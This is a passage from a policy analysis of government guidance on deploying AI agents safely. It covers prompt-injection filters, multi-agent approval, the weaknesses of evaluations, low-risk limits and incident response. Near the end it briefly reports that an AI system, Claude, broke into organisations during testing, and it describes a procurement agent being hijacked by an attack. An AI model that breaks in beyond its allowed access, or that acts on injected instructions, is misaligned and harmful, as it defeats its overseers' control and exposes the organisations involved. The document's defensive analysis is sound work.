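The six agencies set some priorities. They call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and an appendix lists ordinary security practices to have in place before using agents. But those four headings cover much of the document, so a small company with time for five measures could not tell from it which five to choose. The ARC Framework at least sorts its controls into three levels, although it makes human approval of high-impact actions a fundamental requirement in one entry and only a standard control in another.

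The agencies also give no figures for how much any measure reduces risk, and some measures are probably much weaker than others. For example, they recommend filters for prompt injection, but such filters did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. They also recommend scoring how trustworthy an agent is, but the procurement agent would have scored very well before the attack, and the other agents' trust in it was part of the problem.

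The guidance also recommends having several agents approve an action. If an attack had an independent 1% chance of fooling each of three agents, it would fool all three once in a million attempts. But if the agents run on the same model and read the same text, the chance of fooling all three could be close to 1%. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often transfer between models, which suggests that even agents running on different models would not be fully independent.

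Khoo and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated the ARC Framework empirically. IMDA's case studies describe real systems, but the companies involved supplied the accounts, and no case study compares the rate of harm with and without a control.

The six agencies say that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Yet they also tell organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access. If the tests are that poor, passing them is a weak reason to let the procurement agent make payments.

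Evidence about the controls around an agent is more reliable than evidence about the agent's behavior. A company can check whether a token gives access to the contract folder, or whether the payment program refuses an unknown account, without predicting what the agent will do. It therefore has better reason to widen the agent's access after improving those controls than after a few months without incident.

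### The low-risk limit

The guidance is unclear about whether agents should be limited to low-risk work permanently or only at first. Its introduction says to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) repeats this on its website. The conclusion says to begin with low-risk tasks, and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature. Several recommendations also concern "high stakes actions", which would rarely arise if everyone obeyed the limit. The agencies probably want a strict limit for now and expect some organisations to ignore it.

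Many organisations already use agents for sensitive work. According to the first sentence of the guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. IMDA's case studies include the payroll agent and a system that a bank owned by OCBC uses to analyse the source of customers' wealth. The bank gives its agents tax documents but no power to make decisions. That work is sensitive, but the worst likely outcomes are a leak or a misleading draft rather than an unauthorised payment.

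Whether a task counts as "low-risk" also depends on who is judging. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests and sorts them by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person can realistically supervise each step. The agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer. This tier includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos calls fully reversible. However, if an attacker gets into an account after a reset, changing the password again doesn't undo the exposure of any data the attacker has already read.

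### The cases for and against strict limits

The agencies argue that an agent's risks combine in ways that become harder to predict, observe and contain as its authority grows. They therefore advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The incidents since May support this advice. OpenAI, with far more expertise than most companies, was wrong about what its own agents could reach. Granting access too late also usually does less harm than granting it too early, because a company can widen an agent's access next year but may never recover a leaked contract. Withdrawing access is harder once other systems depend on the agent, as they did in the procurement example.

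The limit may, however, exclude the most valuable work. Cyber Sierra says its agent cut the time needed to answer a financial institution's security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Both companies sell the systems they describe, and neither figure includes the cost of a serious mistake, but such savings explain why businesses want to give agents access to sensitive data. The tasks the agencies consider suitable are repetitive and well defined, and ordinary software can often do them more cheaply and predictably.

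Strict limits may also lead employees to use agents secretly, for example by connecting one to the company's email without any of the protections in the guidance. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from the surveys and the modelling study that Canale and Soulis cite. IMDA lists "agent sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of agents within an organisation, as a risk, but gives no data on it.

IMDA's response to OpenClaw shows a possible compromise. It advises against using OpenClaw as supplied for sensitive data or financial transactions, or installing it on a main work computer, but explains how to run it with separate credentials, narrow roles and tested restrictions. This gives employees a permitted way to experiment and lets the company know which agents exist.

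A company could apply the low-risk limit to what the agent can do on its own, regardless of the subject of its work. The procurement agent could then match invoices and prepare payments, while the separate payment program and the finance staff kept control of the money. The company would keep much of the benefit without giving the agent the authority that made the attack so damaging. Because this departs from the agencies' advice on sensitive data, the company would still need to limit which invoices the agent reads and where it can send anything.

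### Official follow-up since May

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a web edition of the guidance, published on 21 July and last modified on 10 September. Its opening is almost identical to the May text.

The Government of Canada has a separate guide for its public servants, the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It says to consider agents only when the intended outcomes are clear, the limits on decisions are explicit, someone is accountable, and the risks can be tested, monitored and managed. These conditions are easier to apply than "low-risk", but the last is hard to meet if the six agencies are right about testing.

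The main American follow-up came in October, after the break-ins during AI testing, when CISA and the NSA led voluntary guidance on securing the sandboxes where developers test advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance is of little use to a company that only wants to buy a procurement agent.

A second document is more relevant to such a company. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and the standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The May guidance had told organisations to test an incident plan but gave little detail on what the plan should contain.

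*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the new practices leave victims exposed. The July incidents lend that concern some support, since two of the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed. A supplier that received fraudulent instructions from another company's procurement agent would be similarly exposed, because it could not read the agent's logs or revoke its credentials. It would need to know whom to call at the company that runs the agent.
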